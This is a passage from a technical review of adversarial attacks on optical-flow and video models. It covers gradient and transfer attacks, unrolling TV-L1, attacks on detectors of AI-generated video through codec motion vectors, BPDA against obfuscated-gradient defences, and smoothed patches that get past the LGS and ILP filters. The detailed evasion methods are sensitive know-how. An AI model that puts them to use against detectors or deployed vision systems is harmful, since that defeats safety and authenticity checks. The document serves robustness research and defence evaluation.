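Inkawhich and colleagues got around this problem by replacing the classical algorithm with a neural network. They sampled UCF-101 clips at 12 frames per second and cut them into stacks of 11 frames, which give ten flow fields. They then ran TV-L1 on the whole dataset and fine-tuned FlowNet2 for six epochs with the TV-L1 flow as the training target, so the network learned to imitate TV-L1, including its mistakes. They also trained three copies of the image classifier ResNet-152, one each on flow from FlowNet2, TV-L1 and Farneback.

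Gradients can be computed through the classifier and FlowNet2 all the way to the pixels. The simplest attack on this system, "one-shot", takes a single signed-gradient step of size $\varepsilon$ on all 11 frames. The "iterative-saliency" attack ranks the frames by the average size of their gradients and changes the most sensitive one first. It moves to the next frame only if the classifier's answer is still correct. A stronger version recomputes the gradients and the ranking after each failure but never changes the same frame twice. The table gives the system's accuracy in per cent.

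| $\varepsilon$ | One-shot | Iterative | Iterative, gradients recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.01 | 74.01 | 74.01 |
| 0.005 | 25.74 | 25.25 | 3.80 |
| 0.015 | 23.63 | 22.08 | 0.78 |
| 0.035 | 12.90 | 11.08 | 0.08 |

$\varepsilon$ is presumably a fraction of the full brightness range, so 0.005 would be a change of about 1.3 on the 0–255 scale. Random guessing among the 101 classes would score about 1%.

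Most of the accuracy lost to the one-shot attack is lost at the smallest strength, and a step seven times larger only halves what remains. This may be because a single gradient, computed at the unaltered video, poorly predicts what happens after a large step. That explanation is more likely than the one Inkawhich and colleagues suggest, which is that many clips lie close to a decision boundary and most of the others lie far from one. In their third column, the attack that recomputes its gradients fools the classifier on nearly every clip with the same limit of 0.005 per pixel, so few clips can be far from a boundary.

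Successful iterative attacks also changed only between two and three frames on average, and nearly 60% of the successes without recomputed gradients needed only one. In one example, changing two frames made the classifier label a rowing clip "front crawl". A single middle frame affects two of the ten flow fields, which may help explain why so few changes suffice. Averaging the predictions over all the stacks in a video gave little protection. At a strength of 0.005, accuracy on whole videos fell from 80.96% to 29.44% under the one-shot attack and to 3.91% with recomputed gradients.

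### The same frames on the classical systems

Inkawhich and colleagues then used gradients from the FlowNet2 system to attack the systems that use real TV-L1 and Farneback flow. In the next table, "iterative" means the version that recomputes gradients.

| $\varepsilon$ | FlowNet2, one-shot | TV-L1, one-shot | Farneback, one-shot | TV-L1, iterative | Farneback, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
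| 0 | 74.01 | 69.61 | 68.94 | 69.61 | 68.94 |
| 0.005 | 25.74 | 65.34 | 68.26 | 62.49 | 65.48 |
| 0.015 | 23.63 | 58.66 | 60.34 | 54.85 | 53.84 |
| 0.02 | 19.97 | 50.19 | 40.56 | 43.53 | 36.62 |
| 0.035 | 12.90 | 29.76 | 28.01 | 23.75 | 25.10 |

At the smallest strength, the one-shot attack cuts the FlowNet2 system's accuracy by about 65% of its starting value, the TV-L1 system's by 6% and the Farneback system's by 1%. At the largest strength, the accuracy of both classical systems falls below 30%, but it is still higher than the FlowNet2 system's accuracy at the smallest strength.

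This gap combines the effects of the flow algorithm and the classifier, because the transferred frames are processed by a different flow algorithm and by different classifier weights. To separate the two effects, one could attack the TV-L1 classifier itself and use FlowNet2 only to supply the missing gradient through the flow step.

The experiment also lacks a control with random noise. A one-shot step changes almost every pixel by $\varepsilon$, and classical algorithms compare brightness directly, so random noise of the same size might damage their flow too. The Farneback system's accuracy fell from 60.34% to 40.56% between strengths of 0.015 and 0.02, which could be due to the adversarial pattern or only to the size of the change. Inkawhich and colleagues found that the attack transferred better to TV-L1 at low strengths and to Farneback at high ones, but could not explain why. FlowNet2's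 fine-tuning on TV-L1 output may explain the better transfer to TV-L1 at low strengths.

Inkawhich and colleagues describe both attacks on the classical systems as black-box, but the iterative one needs the target's output. After changing each frame, it checks whether the target still gives the right label and stops at the first mistake, so it gets up to 11 attempts per stack, and a success on any of them counts. It is therefore a query attack as well as a transfer attack. The feedback helped surprisingly little. At a strength of 0.035, the iterative attack lowered accuracy by six points more than the one-shot attack on TV-L1 and three points more on Farneback, compared with nearly 13 on FlowNet2.

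A column in the study's appendix lists the FlowNet2 system's accuracy under the iterative attack as 0.03, 0.01 and "<0.01", where the main results give 3.80%, 1.45% and 0.78%. The appendix entries appear to be fractions, although the table's other figures are percentages. Reading the 0.03 as a percentage would understate the remaining accuracy more than a hundredfold.

### TV-L1 as a neural network

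Inkawhich and colleagues call classical flow algorithms "non-differentiable" in one place and "nontrivially differentiable" in another. For TV-L1 the second description is closer. The algorithm looks for the flow $u = (u_1, u_2)$ that minimises

$$\sum_{x} \big(|\nabla u_1| + |\nabla u_2|\big) + \lambda\,|I_1(x+u) - I_0(x)| ,$$

where the first part penalises abrupt changes in the flow and the second penalises differences in brightness. It starts with a rough flow, shifts the second frame back by that flow and measures the remaining brightness difference $\rho$ at each pixel. It then corrects the flow, smooths the result and repeats. With $\nabla I$ as the brightness gradient of the shifted frame and $\theta$ as a small constant, the correction is

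$$\begin{cases} \lambda\theta\,\nabla I & \text{if } \rho < -\lambda\theta|\nabla I|^2,\\ -\lambda\theta\,\nabla I & \text{if } \rho > \lambda\theta|\nabla I|^2,\\ -\rho\,\nabla I / |\nabla I|^2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The correction is continuous, although its separate cases make it look like a hard threshold. At $\rho = -\lambda\theta|\nabla I|^2$, for example, the first and third lines both give $\lambda\theta\,\nabla I$. The correction has kinks where the cases meet and is differentiable everywhere else, like many functions used in neural networks.

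Fan, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-End Learning of Motion Representation for Video Understanding*, used this property to turn TV-L1 into a network called TVNet. They "unrolled" the algorithm by writing each iteration as a layer, so that a backward pass could run through all of them. This took only small changes. They replaced the convergence test with a fixed number of iterations, used a simpler form of interpolation to shift the frames, and added small constants to two divisions. One of the divisions contains $|\nabla u|$, which is zero wherever the background is still. The algorithm itself works there, but without the constant its derivative would require a division by zero.

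On the eight annotated image pairs of the Middlebury flow benchmark, an untrained TVNet with 50 iterations had an average error of 2.93 pixels against the true flow, and TV-L1 with the same settings had 2.86. Similar errors alone do not prove that the two methods return the same field, but they also share nearly all their arithmetic. TV-L1 therefore has a computable gradient, although the usual code does not calculate it. The same approach would probably work for Farneback, which also consists mostly of smooth operations.

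Copying TV-L1 faithfully at full quality is harder. The standard version in the comparison used five image scales, five rounds of shifting at each scale and 50 iterations per round, for a total of 1,250, and its error was 0.66 pixels. The largest TVNet had 50 iterations. A backward pass through 1,250 layers needs the intermediate results of all of them, which takes a lot of memory but is not impossible. The small differences between TVNet and TV-L1 may also accumulate, since the largest gap, 0.21 pixels, came from the only setting with more than one scale.

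An attacker would also want to leave TVNet untrained. Training cut its error to 0.35 pixels by changing the function it computes, so it no longer matches the TV-L1 in the target. Fan and colleagues built TVNet to train better action recognisers and ran no attacks with it, so their work shows that the missing gradient is available but not how much damage an attacker could do with it.

### Steps with real jumps

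Some other steps in a video pipeline have outputs that stay constant while the input changes slightly, then jump to a new value. The derivative of such a step is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump, so rewriting the code cannot produce a useful gradient for the step itself. Usually, though, the jump depends on a quantity that varies smoothly.

| Step | What jumps | What varies smoothly underneath |
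|---|---|---|
| Rounding flow to image levels | The stored value | The flow before rounding |
| Confidence threshold | Whether a detection counts | The confidence score |
| Frame selection | Which frames the model receives | Each frame's relevance score |
| Matching tracks to detections | Which object continues which track | The cost of each possible match |
| Block matching in a video codec | The motion vector | The cost of each candidate block |

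In their 2018 study, Inkawhich and colleagues clipped flow values to the range from −20 to 20 pixels and stored them as greyscale images. If those images have the usual 256 levels, each level covers about 0.16 pixels of motion, and rounding may remove smaller changes.

An attacker can change the result of a matching step by targeting the costs it compares. Suppose a tracker is following two people, A and B, and finds two detections in the next frame. Pairing A with detection 1 and B with detection 2 has a total cost of 0.70, and the opposite pairing has a total cost of 0.80. The tracker picks the pairing with the lower total. Small changes to the image don't change that choice, so its gradient is zero. But if the costs come from a differentiable network, the difference of 0.10 between the totals has a gradient, and an attacker can use it to reduce the difference until it changes sign and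 the two identities swap. *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that selection by rank has the same weakness in video language models that choose frames by a differentiable relevance score.

### Video compression

A video codec such as H.264 stores most frames as changes to earlier ones. For each block of pixels, it finds the best-matching block in a previous frame and records the offset as a motion vector. Some systems use these vectors in place of optical flow because they take less computation. In *CivicBench*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) tested whether this substitution makes detectors of AI-generated video harder to attack.

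They first derived a limit on how stable the vectors are. The cost of a match is the average absolute difference between the pixels of two blocks. If an attacker may change every pixel in both frames by at most $\varepsilon$, each cost changes by at most $2\varepsilon$, and the difference between two costs by at most $4\varepsilon$. A vector therefore cannot change if the best match leads the runner-up by more than $4\varepsilon$. In their clips, the median lead was 0.15 to 0.34 on the 0–255 scale. Guaranteeing stability against a change of one level requires a lead of more than 4, which only 5% to 11% of blocks had.

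The other blocks are not all easy to flip, because the attacker's best change for one block may not suit its neighbours. A flip can also be trivial, such as a shift of one pixel in a uniform area. When Cakiroglu and colleagues counted only rival matches at least two pixels away from the chosen one, the share of safe blocks rose to between 15% and 25%, which still leaves most of the motion field without a guarantee.

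Some attacks on the detectors replaced the codec's motion search with RAFT to get a gradient. Others searched through the real codec using only the detector's score, with up to 1,000 queries per clip at each strength. A clip counted as lost if any attack succeeded. The table gives the percentage of generated clips that two motion-vector detectors still caught on two general benchmarks.

| Detector and benchmark | No attack | Change of 2 levels | Change of 4 levels |
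|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM-MV, AIGVDBench | 35.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| STREAM-MV, GenVidBench | 78.0 | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| MV-MobileNet, AIGVDBench | 56.9 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| MV-MobileNet, GenVidBench | 95.6 | 72.0 | 71.1 |

The last row is the exception. Doubling the permitted change lowered MV-MobileNet's detection rate by less than one point. The model may be more robust when trained and tested on that benchmark, but the search may also have stopped making progress, and a longer or better one might lower the rate further.

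The study's own detector, Tau-Anchor, held up much better than MV-MobileNet, even though Tau-Anchor gives an attacker exact gradients and MV-MobileNet sits behind a codec. Tau-Anchor's developers trained it on attacked clips, starting from an image encoder that had also been trained on attacked inputs. At four levels, it still caught 88.3% of the generated clips on AIGVDBench, while MV-MobileNet caught 5.1%.

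Compression can also interfere with an attack afterward, when a platform re-encodes an uploaded file. Cakiroglu and colleagues tested this on STREAM, a detector that uses more of the encoded stream than the motion vectors. Of the changes that had caused STREAM to classify a real clip as generated, 53% still worked after H.264 compression at default quality, and 20% still worked after the video had also gone through a stronger conversion to 360 pixels high. They then ran a search that evaluated each candidate change after the conversion. At a strength of four levels, it succeeded on 38% of real clips. A fixed conversion therefore weakens an attack designed without it, but the attacker can include the conversion in the search.

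Attackers who want gradients instead need a smooth imitation of the codec. Developers of video watermarks need one too, because they train watermarks to survive compression. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) concludes that no compact differentiable expression reproduces a modern video codec. *COVER* (2026) trains with blur, resampling and a little noise, which imitate the damage compression does but not the codec's decisions, so its evaluation uses only real codecs. Another approach is to train a network to imitate the codec, but *Differentiable Proxy Learning for Adaptive Quantization Control in H.264 Video Coding* (2026) points out that researchers have paid much less attention to how faithful such imitations are.

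### Protection or cost

An attacker has four main options when a motion step blocks the gradient. The easiest is to replace the step with a trained flow network, which anyone can download, but the network may respond to different pixels than the real algorithm does. The attacker can reduce this mismatch by running the real step forwards and using the replacement only for gradients, a method called BPDA. Unrolling the algorithm is more accurate where the step has a derivative, but it requires the algorithm's exact settings and enough memory. If the step is discontinuous, the attacker can get a search direction from a smooth approximation but has to check every result on the real system.

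The last option is to use only the system's responses, either to estimate the gradient or to guide a genetic algorithm, as in the infrared attack on optical flow. This works with any motion step but can take many queries.

A missing gradient therefore makes more work for the attacker but offers little protection by itself. It makes no difference to outsiders without the weights, who would have used transfer or queries anyway. It hinders attackers who have the classifier's weights, such as an insider at the developer, but they will often have the flow code as well, which lets them unroll it.

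It is unclear how much this hinders such an insider. The 2018 transfer results probably overstate the effect, because Inkawhich and colleagues computed their changes without the weights of the TV-L1 classifier. The direct test would be an iterative attack on that classifier through an unrolled TV-L1, which none of these studies ran. Until someone does, the TV-L1 system's 65.34% accuracy at a strength of 0.005 is best read as a measure of its resistance to gradients computed on another model, and as an upper limit on its accuracy against an attacker who computes gradients through the system itself.

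## Defences that block gradients, and tests that take them into account

A classical flow algorithm blocks the attacker's gradient by accident. Many defences also block it, some by design. This can make them look much stronger than they are, because an attack may fail only because it had no usable gradient.

### How a gradient gets lost

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine image-classification defences from one conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on blocking the gradient. Within the limits that the defences' own developers had set, new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Athalye and colleagues describe three kinds of blocked gradient:

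- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step such as rounding or causes numerical errors.
- Random gradients come from defences that alter the input or the network differently on every run, so the gradient from one run may not suit the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation. If each of 100 steps halves the gradient, less than a billionth of a billionth of it remains.

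Against randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Against a long chain, the attacker can change variables and search directly among the images that the chain would produce. The remedy for shattered gradients is BPDA, short for backward pass differentiable approximation. With $g$ as the blocked step, $f$ as the network behind it and $h$ as a differentiable stand-in for $g$, the attacker computes $f(g(x))$ exactly and takes only the slope from $h$. Many defences alter the image so little that $g(x) \approx x$, and then the stand-in can be the identity, whose slope is 1:

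$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \;\approx\; \nabla_z f(z)\,\big|_{z=g(x)} .$$

Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth, and the attacker's loss rises by 2 for each unit of the rounded value. A pixel at 0.52 reaches the network as 0.5. Raising it to 0.53 does not change the rounded value, so the true derivative is zero and an ordinary gradient attack makes no progress. BPDA treats the rounding as if it had slope 1, which gives an overall slope of 2, so the attack raises the pixel. With steps of 0.02 and a limit of 0.04 on the total change, the first step gives 0.54, which still rounds to 0.5. The second gives 0.56, which rounds to 0.6 and raises the loss by 0.2.

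A pixel that starts at 0.50 can only reach 0.54, so rounding cancels its change. But if pixel values are evenly spread, four in ten pixels can cross a rounding threshold within the limit, and each of those changes by 0.1, so the average change after rounding is 0.04, the same as without the defence. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, but its average slope is 1, which is why the identity works.

In BPDA, the forward pass has to stay exact. When Athalye and colleagues used the differentiable approximation in both the forward and backward passes, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and useless against another. Even with an exact forward pass, BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because its gradients are only approximate.

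One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. Its developers measured 50% accuracy under their own attack, but BPDA reduced this to 1% with half the permitted change. When the developers added adversarial training, they measured 80%. BPDA reduced that to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

In the developers' own results, perturbations transferred from another model had cut the adversarially trained version's accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack had left it at 80%. This was a warning sign, because an attacker with the weights can always ignore them and use transfer instead, so a white-box attack that does worse than transfer is not working properly. Other warning signs are a single-step attack that beats a multi-step one, a random search that succeeds where gradients fail, and a larger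 perturbation limit that brings little or no extra success, as with the detector MV-MobileNet on one benchmark.

### Poor stand-ins, and defences designed to defeat them

How well BPDA works depends on how closely the stand-in's slopes match those of the real step. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) measured how much this matters for BaRT, a defence that passes each image through a random sequence of transformations. BaRT's developers had tested it with small neural networks trained to imitate the transformations. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence and compared several sources of gradients. The table gives the rebuilt defence's accuracy in per cent on a ten-class image dataset.

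| Gradient used by the attacker | Full defence | Differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1 | 87.4 |
| Mostly learned stand-ins | 52.3 | 65.3 |
| Identity | 36.5 | 41.3 |
| Exact wherever it exists, learned elsewhere | 25.2 | 26.1 |

Attacks that used the learned stand-ins did worse than attacks that ignored the transformations. This was partly because each output pixel of a stand-in depended only on input pixels within about 11 positions, while cropping a 224-pixel image can move its content much further. Errors also multiply when an attacker backpropagates through several stand-ins in a row.

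*Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) presents a defence intended to make every stand-in poor by violating the condition $g(x) \approx x$. The defence compresses the image, then randomly stretches and squeezes it along a grid. The result still shows the same object, but its pixels differ greatly from those of the original. An attack combining BPDA and EOT made the classifier give the attacker's chosen label for only 7% of images.

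However, Qiu and colleagues also tried an attack that computes gradients through the random distortion alone, then checks each candidate on the complete defence. It succeeded on 40% of images after 50 rounds and 90% after 10,000. Even when $g(x)$ differs too much from $x$ for the identity to stand in for $g$, a better approximation may exist. The obvious next test would use real gradients through the distortion and treat the compression as the identity.

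Qiu and colleagues consider their successful attack impractical because 10,000 rounds took almost 20 hours. They also found that compressing the image three times kept the attack's success rate below 50% for at least that long. Athalye and colleagues reject such arguments, saying that a defence is not more robust just because it takes longer to break. For video, 20 hours is too long to compute a frame-specific perturbation for a live feed, but an attacker could accept that delay for a patch that is computed once and printed many times.

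*Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021) describes a defence with five different non-differentiable transformations, on the theory that no single differentiable stand-in could match them all. The defence kept 60% accuracy under BPDA, while those it was compared with kept 2% or less. But an attacker could use a separate stand-in for each transformation. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019) uses a more varied set of attacks to test a defence whose transformation contains sign and projection steps. The attacks include one that replaces those steps with smooth stand-ins and another that replaces the whole transformation with the identity and averages over 500 random samples.

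### Two filters against patches

In *Detection Defenses*, Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2023) designed the first defence-aware attacks on optical flow, which optimise a patch against the network and its defence together. They studied two defences, both filters that look for patches by their sharp edges. Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS), which comes from image classification, darkens the suspicious pixels. Inpainting with Laplacian Prior (ILP), designed for action recognition based on optical flow, fills them in from their surroundings. Earlier tests of both filters on optical flow had used patches trained without taking the filters into account.

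Both filters first measure edge strength, or how abruptly the image changes at each pixel. LGS uses first derivatives and ILP uses second derivatives. They rescale the result so that the weakest edge in the image scores 0 and the strongest scores 1, then divide the image into overlapping blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. If the total edge strength in a block exceeds a threshold, the filter flags every pixel in it. ILP then checks the flagged pixels individually and releases those with weak edges. With $\bar G$ as a pixel's rescaled edge strength and $M$ as 1 for flagged pixels and 0 for others, LGS replaces the pixel value $I$ with

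$$I_{\text{LGS}} = \big(1 - \text{clip}(15\,\bar G\, M)\big)\, I ,$$

where clip limits its argument to the range from 0 to 1. A flagged pixel with an edge strength of 0.02 loses 30% of its brightness. At 0.067 or more, it turns black.

Several of these operations block gradients. Scheurer and colleagues ran them normally in the forward pass and replaced them in the backward pass as follows.

| Operation | Filter | Stand-in for the backward pass |
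|---|---|---|
| Flagging blocks | Both | Identity |
| Releasing pixels with weak edges | ILP | Identity |
| Clipping | LGS | Slope 1 inside the range, 0 outside |
| Repainting | ILP | Slope 1 for untouched pixels, 0 for repainted ones |

Clipping caused most of the trouble for LGS. Once the filter turns a patch pixel black, the flow network receives black whatever colour the attacker chooses, so a slope of zero is correct but useless. If the filter removes the whole patch, the attacker gets no information about how to improve it. Scheurer and colleagues therefore added a second term to the cosine loss from the original patch attack. For LGS, with $P$ as the patch, the attacker minimises

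$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cosine}} + \alpha\,\|\nabla P\| ,$$

and for ILP the penalty uses second derivatives instead. The penalty favours smoother patches even when no gradient comes back from the network. When the patch's edges become weak enough compared with the rest of the image, the filter leaves it alone, and the cosine term can guide the search again.

They trained patches 100 pixels across for seven flow networks and tested them on KITTI. For the area outside the patch, the table shows how far, in pixels, the attack moved each system's predicted flow from its unattacked prediction.

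| Patch optimised against | FlowNetC, no filter | FlowNetC, LGS | FlowNetC, ILP | RAFT, no filter | RAFT, LGS | RAFT, ILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network only | 73.74 | 3.75 | 4.66 | 0.33 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Network and LGS | 50.46 | 23.36 | 23.04 | 0.25 | 1.46 | 1.48 |
| Network and ILP | 56.56 | 10.99 | 55.26 | 0.20 | 1.47 | 1.49 |

Both filters, ILP and LGS, cut the deviation in FlowNetC's output by about 95% against an ordinary patch. When the attacker takes the filter into account, ILP loses most of its benefit and the deviation rises back to 55.26 pixels. The deviation with LGS is lower, at 23.36 pixels, but this may partly reflect the limits of the attack.

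The optimiser made a large difference. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the LGS-aware patches did not move FlowNetC's flow by more than 4 pixels at any setting. With small signed-gradient steps, patches trained with the same loss and stand-ins moved it by about 23 pixels. If Scheurer and colleagues had tried only plain gradient descent, they could have concluded that LGS withstands defence-aware attacks.

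### The harm to good networks

The ordinary patch moves RAFT's flow by only 0.33 pixels, so RAFT barely needs a filter. Adding LGS increases this shift to 1.45 pixels. LGS also raises RAFT's error against the true flow on unattacked frames from 0.63 to 1.42 pixels, and ILP raises that error to 1.36. (The 0.63 is much lower than the error of about 5.9 in earlier experiments, probably because Scheurer and colleagues used a version of RAFT trained on KITTI.) All three kinds of patch moved the flow of every network except FlowNetC more with a filter than without one.

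Street scenes contain many sharp edges that are not part of a patch. The filters remove detail there too, and flow networks need that detail to match one frame to the next. Scheurer and colleagues stress that the filters harm accurate networks most, but this is true only of the relative increase in error. LGS raised GMA's error by more than 150% and SpyNet's by about 4%, but in pixels SpyNet's error rose slightly more, by 1.12 compared with 0.94 for GMA.

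To find out why the deviation rose, Scheurer and colleagues made a checkerboard patch by hand, with very strong edges but no optimisation against any network. It moved RAFT's flow by only 0.19 pixels without a filter, but by 1.45 pixels with LGS, the same as the optimised patch, and by 1.53 with ILP. The damage therefore comes from the patch's effect on the filter.

The rescaling step may explain how this works. The checkerboard contains the strongest edges in the image, so rescaling lowers the score of every other edge. The filter then acts mainly on the patch and leaves more of the street unchanged, which changes the flow across the whole image. Scheurer and colleagues observed that this improved the flow in large areas.

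This complicates their conclusion that the filters reduce robustness. The conclusion is correct by their measure, because the prediction changes more under attack. But the measure counts it as damage when a patch improves the prediction by stopping the filter from degrading the rest of the picture, and such a patch poses little threat. The higher error on ordinary frames is a better argument against using the filters on RAFT, because it occurs even without an attack.

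With LGS, the checkerboard moved FlowNetC's flow by 3.69 pixels, and the ordinary patch moved it by 3.75. LGS therefore probably removed nearly all the direct effect of the ordinary patch, and most of the remaining shift came from the filter itself. Changing FlowNetC's architecture worked better, since the flow of a modified version moved by only 1.78 pixels with no filter.

The filter settings may also exaggerate the harm. Scheurer and colleagues chose them to protect FlowNetC from an ordinary patch and then used them for every network. They set the factor in the LGS formula to 15, whereas the original work on classification used 2.3, which turned a flagged pixel black only if its edge strength reached 0.43. A gentler filter might harm RAFT less, though RAFT would still gain little from it.

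### The stochastic-resonance defence

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* proposes a defence that averages features from shifted copies of the image, without removing anything from the image. The defence shifts each copy by up to a few pixels, runs part of the network on it, and shifts the resulting features back into line before averaging them. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 copies. An adversarial perturbation depends on precise pixel positions, so its effects should differ between copies and partly cancel out.

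If the effects on the $N$ copies were unrelated, averaging would shrink them by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, to about 14% of their original size for 49 copies. They are not entirely unrelated. Under an attack that took the averaging into account, the average correlation $\rho$ between copies ranged from 0.09 to 0.41 across the layers of an image classifier. For effects of equal size, the average shrinks to

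$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}}$$

of the original. With 49 copies, this gives between 33% and 65%, so the averaging helps much less than the ideal case suggests.

The paper reports accuracy under a defence-aware attack only for image classification on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. On an adversarially trained network, the defence raised accuracy under a 100-step attack from 46.4% to 55.2%. When the attacker computed gradients through all the shifted copies, accuracy fell to 52.4%, a loss of about a third of the defence's benefit.

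The paper reports no such result for optical flow, so the 29.2% of lost accuracy that the defence recovers on RAFT is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows about the averaging. The test used DAVIS, a set of videos without annotated flow, so recovery was presumably measured against RAFT's prediction on the unattacked video. Testing the defence against such an attacker would need no differentiable stand-ins, because shifting and averaging are both differentiable.

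The paper presents the resources needed for a defence-aware attack as an additional protection. For one image of 224 by 224 pixels, standard inference uses 346 megabytes of memory and the attack uses 10.6 gigabytes, which the paper calls impractical on standard hardware. Many gaming graphics cards have more memory than that. An attacker can also compute the averaged features first, then process the copies one at a time in the backward pass. This takes longer but needs little more memory than processing a single copy.

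### Attackers who do not know about the defence

If an attacker computes perturbations without the defence, the test result largely reflects the attacker's ignorance of that defence. When FlowNetC was defended with the ILP filter, a patch did almost 12 times as much damage if the attacker knew about the filter. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to attackers who are unaware of the defence a bare minimum, and see no justification for studying such attackers.

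That goes a little too far, because a real attacker who downloads a ready-made pattern and prints it may not know what filter a car uses. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested LGS in this situation, using patches optimised against 11 object detectors without a defence. LGS raised the detectors' mean score for finding people from about 31 to 72 out of 100, and it also worked against printed patches. But adding a smoothness term to the patch's loss easily bypassed it, as with optical flow.

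Zheng and colleagues found other defences more resistant. They attribute the strength of two of them to complex or random components that make attacks hard to optimise. These components may also be blocking gradients, so a better attack might lower those two defences' scores too.

The value of protecting against attackers who don't know about the defence also depends on how often they attack. On FlowNetC, LGS adds about 1.3 pixels of error to every unattacked frame and prevents about 70 pixels of deviation on a frame with an ordinary patch. If a pixel of deviation is as bad as a pixel of error, LGS has a net benefit on FlowNetC only when more than about one frame in 55 contains such a patch, and it has no net benefit on RAFT however common the patches are.

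Attackers can also easily learn about the defence. LGS and ILP are both public, and anyone who buys a product can test patches on it until one works. The attacker does not even need to know which of the two is in use. The patch optimised against ILP shifted the flow estimates of the LGS-protected FlowNetC by 10.99 pixels, nearly three times as far as the ordinary patch did.

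## Transfer between optical flow networks, and what explains it

An attacker who lacks a flow network's weights can compute an attack on a surrogate, a model whose weights the attacker has, and hope that it transfers to the target. In tests between flow networks, transfer has ranged from almost complete to none. Researchers have also traced one network's weakness to a specific layer and used what they learned to design a patch by hand.

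### One patch on seven methods

Ranjan and colleagues optimised a single patch on FlowNet2 and PWC-Net together and tested it on seven methods. Two of these, LDOF and EpicFlow, were classical. LDOF works from image derivatives, while EpicFlow matches scattered points and fills in the flow between them. In the main test, the patch moved as if attached to a stationary object in the scene, with its position in each frame computed from KITTI's records of depth and camera motion. In a second test, the patch stayed still relative to the camera. The table gives the EPE against the true flow, in pixels.

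| Method | Used to make the patch? | No patch | Patch moves with the scene | Patch fixed to the camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | Yes | 11.90 | 36.13 | 30.99 |
| PWC-Net | Yes | 11.03 | 11.01 | 11.16 |
| FlowNetC | No | 14.56 | 86.12 | 77.78 |
| SpyNet | No | 20.26 | 20.39 | 20.65 |
| Back2Future | No | 17.49 | 17.44 | 17.76 |
| EpicFlow | No | 4.52 | 4.66 | 4.57 |
| LDOF | No | 9.20 | 9.17 | 9.30 |

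The moving patch raised the error by 492% for FlowNetC, 1% for SpyNet, 3% for EpicFlow and 0% for LDOF. When the transferred patch was fixed to the camera, it raised FlowNetC's error nearly as much as a 102-pixel patch optimised on FlowNetC itself, which had raised it to 82.41 pixels.

FlowNetC was not truly unseen, however, because FlowNet2 is made of five smaller networks, the first of which is a FlowNetC. The optimiser therefore shaped the patch partly with gradients from a copy of the target's architecture. Even if the two copies have different weights, this is transfer within a family, and an attacker facing an unfamiliar design can't count on it. The input-scaling mistake in the 2019 experiments probably also inflated the 492% figure.

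The low figures also need careful interpretation, because PWC-Net's error did not rise even though it was one of the networks used to make the patch. The optimiser apparently found no patch that works on PWC-Net, so there was little to transfer to SpyNet and Back2Future, which have a similar pyramid design. SpyNet's 1% is therefore weak evidence about whether a patch that did fool PWC-Net would also fool SpyNet.

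### Universal noise on five networks

Schmalfuss and colleagues ran a fuller test, using each of five networks in turn as the surrogate. For each surrogate, they trained a universal perturbation on KITTI's training frames, with the same pattern in both frames and an average change of 0.5% of the brightness range. They then added it to the test frames and ran all five networks on them. In the table, the columns are the surrogates and the rows are the networks tested. Each entry is the EPE between the attacked and unattacked predictions, in pixels.

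| Tested on | Made on RAFT | Made on GMA | Made on PWC-Net | Made on FlowNet2 | Made on SpyNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | 3.52 | 3.19 | 2.52 | 2.88 | 1.87 |
| GMA | 3.95 | 3.81 | 2.97 | 3.12 | 2.14 |
| PWC-Net | 0.85 | 0.75 | 2.99 | 1.53 | 2.19 |
| FlowNet2 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 2.22 | 3.29 | 2.69 |
| SpyNet | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 2.25 |

A perturbation made on RAFT moves GMA's flow by 3.95 pixels, more than GMA's own perturbation does, but moves SpyNet's by only 0.46. GMA extends RAFT, so this is again transfer within a family. SpyNet's perturbation moves every network's flow by about two to three pixels. Schmalfuss and colleagues suggest that networks with transferable perturbations rely on robust features that generalise well, while the fine patterns made on RAFT and GMA affect only those two. They infer this from the transfer figures and the look of the patterns, and did not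 test it by changing a network.

The size of the shift depends more on the target network than on the surrogate. Excluding each network's own perturbation, the average shift ranges from 1.4 to 2.2 pixels across surrogates and from 0.5 to 3.0 pixels across targets. The predictions of RAFT and GMA shift by at least 1.87 pixels whatever the surrogate. SpyNet's predictions shift by at most 0.60 pixels under another network's perturbation, perhaps partly because all the perturbations are designed to produce zero flow and SpyNet already predicts short vectors.

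The pattern is clearer in the same experiment on the animated film Sintel, where RAFT's flow moved by 6.8 to 8.4 pixels and GMA's by 5.7 to 7.3, whichever network supplied the perturbation. An attacker with only SpyNet would get about 80% of the shift they could get with RAFT's own weights, so keeping the weights secret protects RAFT very little against this kind of attack. The matrix has no column for random noise, though. If a fixed random pattern of the same size also moved RAFT's flow by several pixels on Sintel, the result would reflect RAFT's general sensitivity more than transfer.

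### Frame-specific noise and the consistency term

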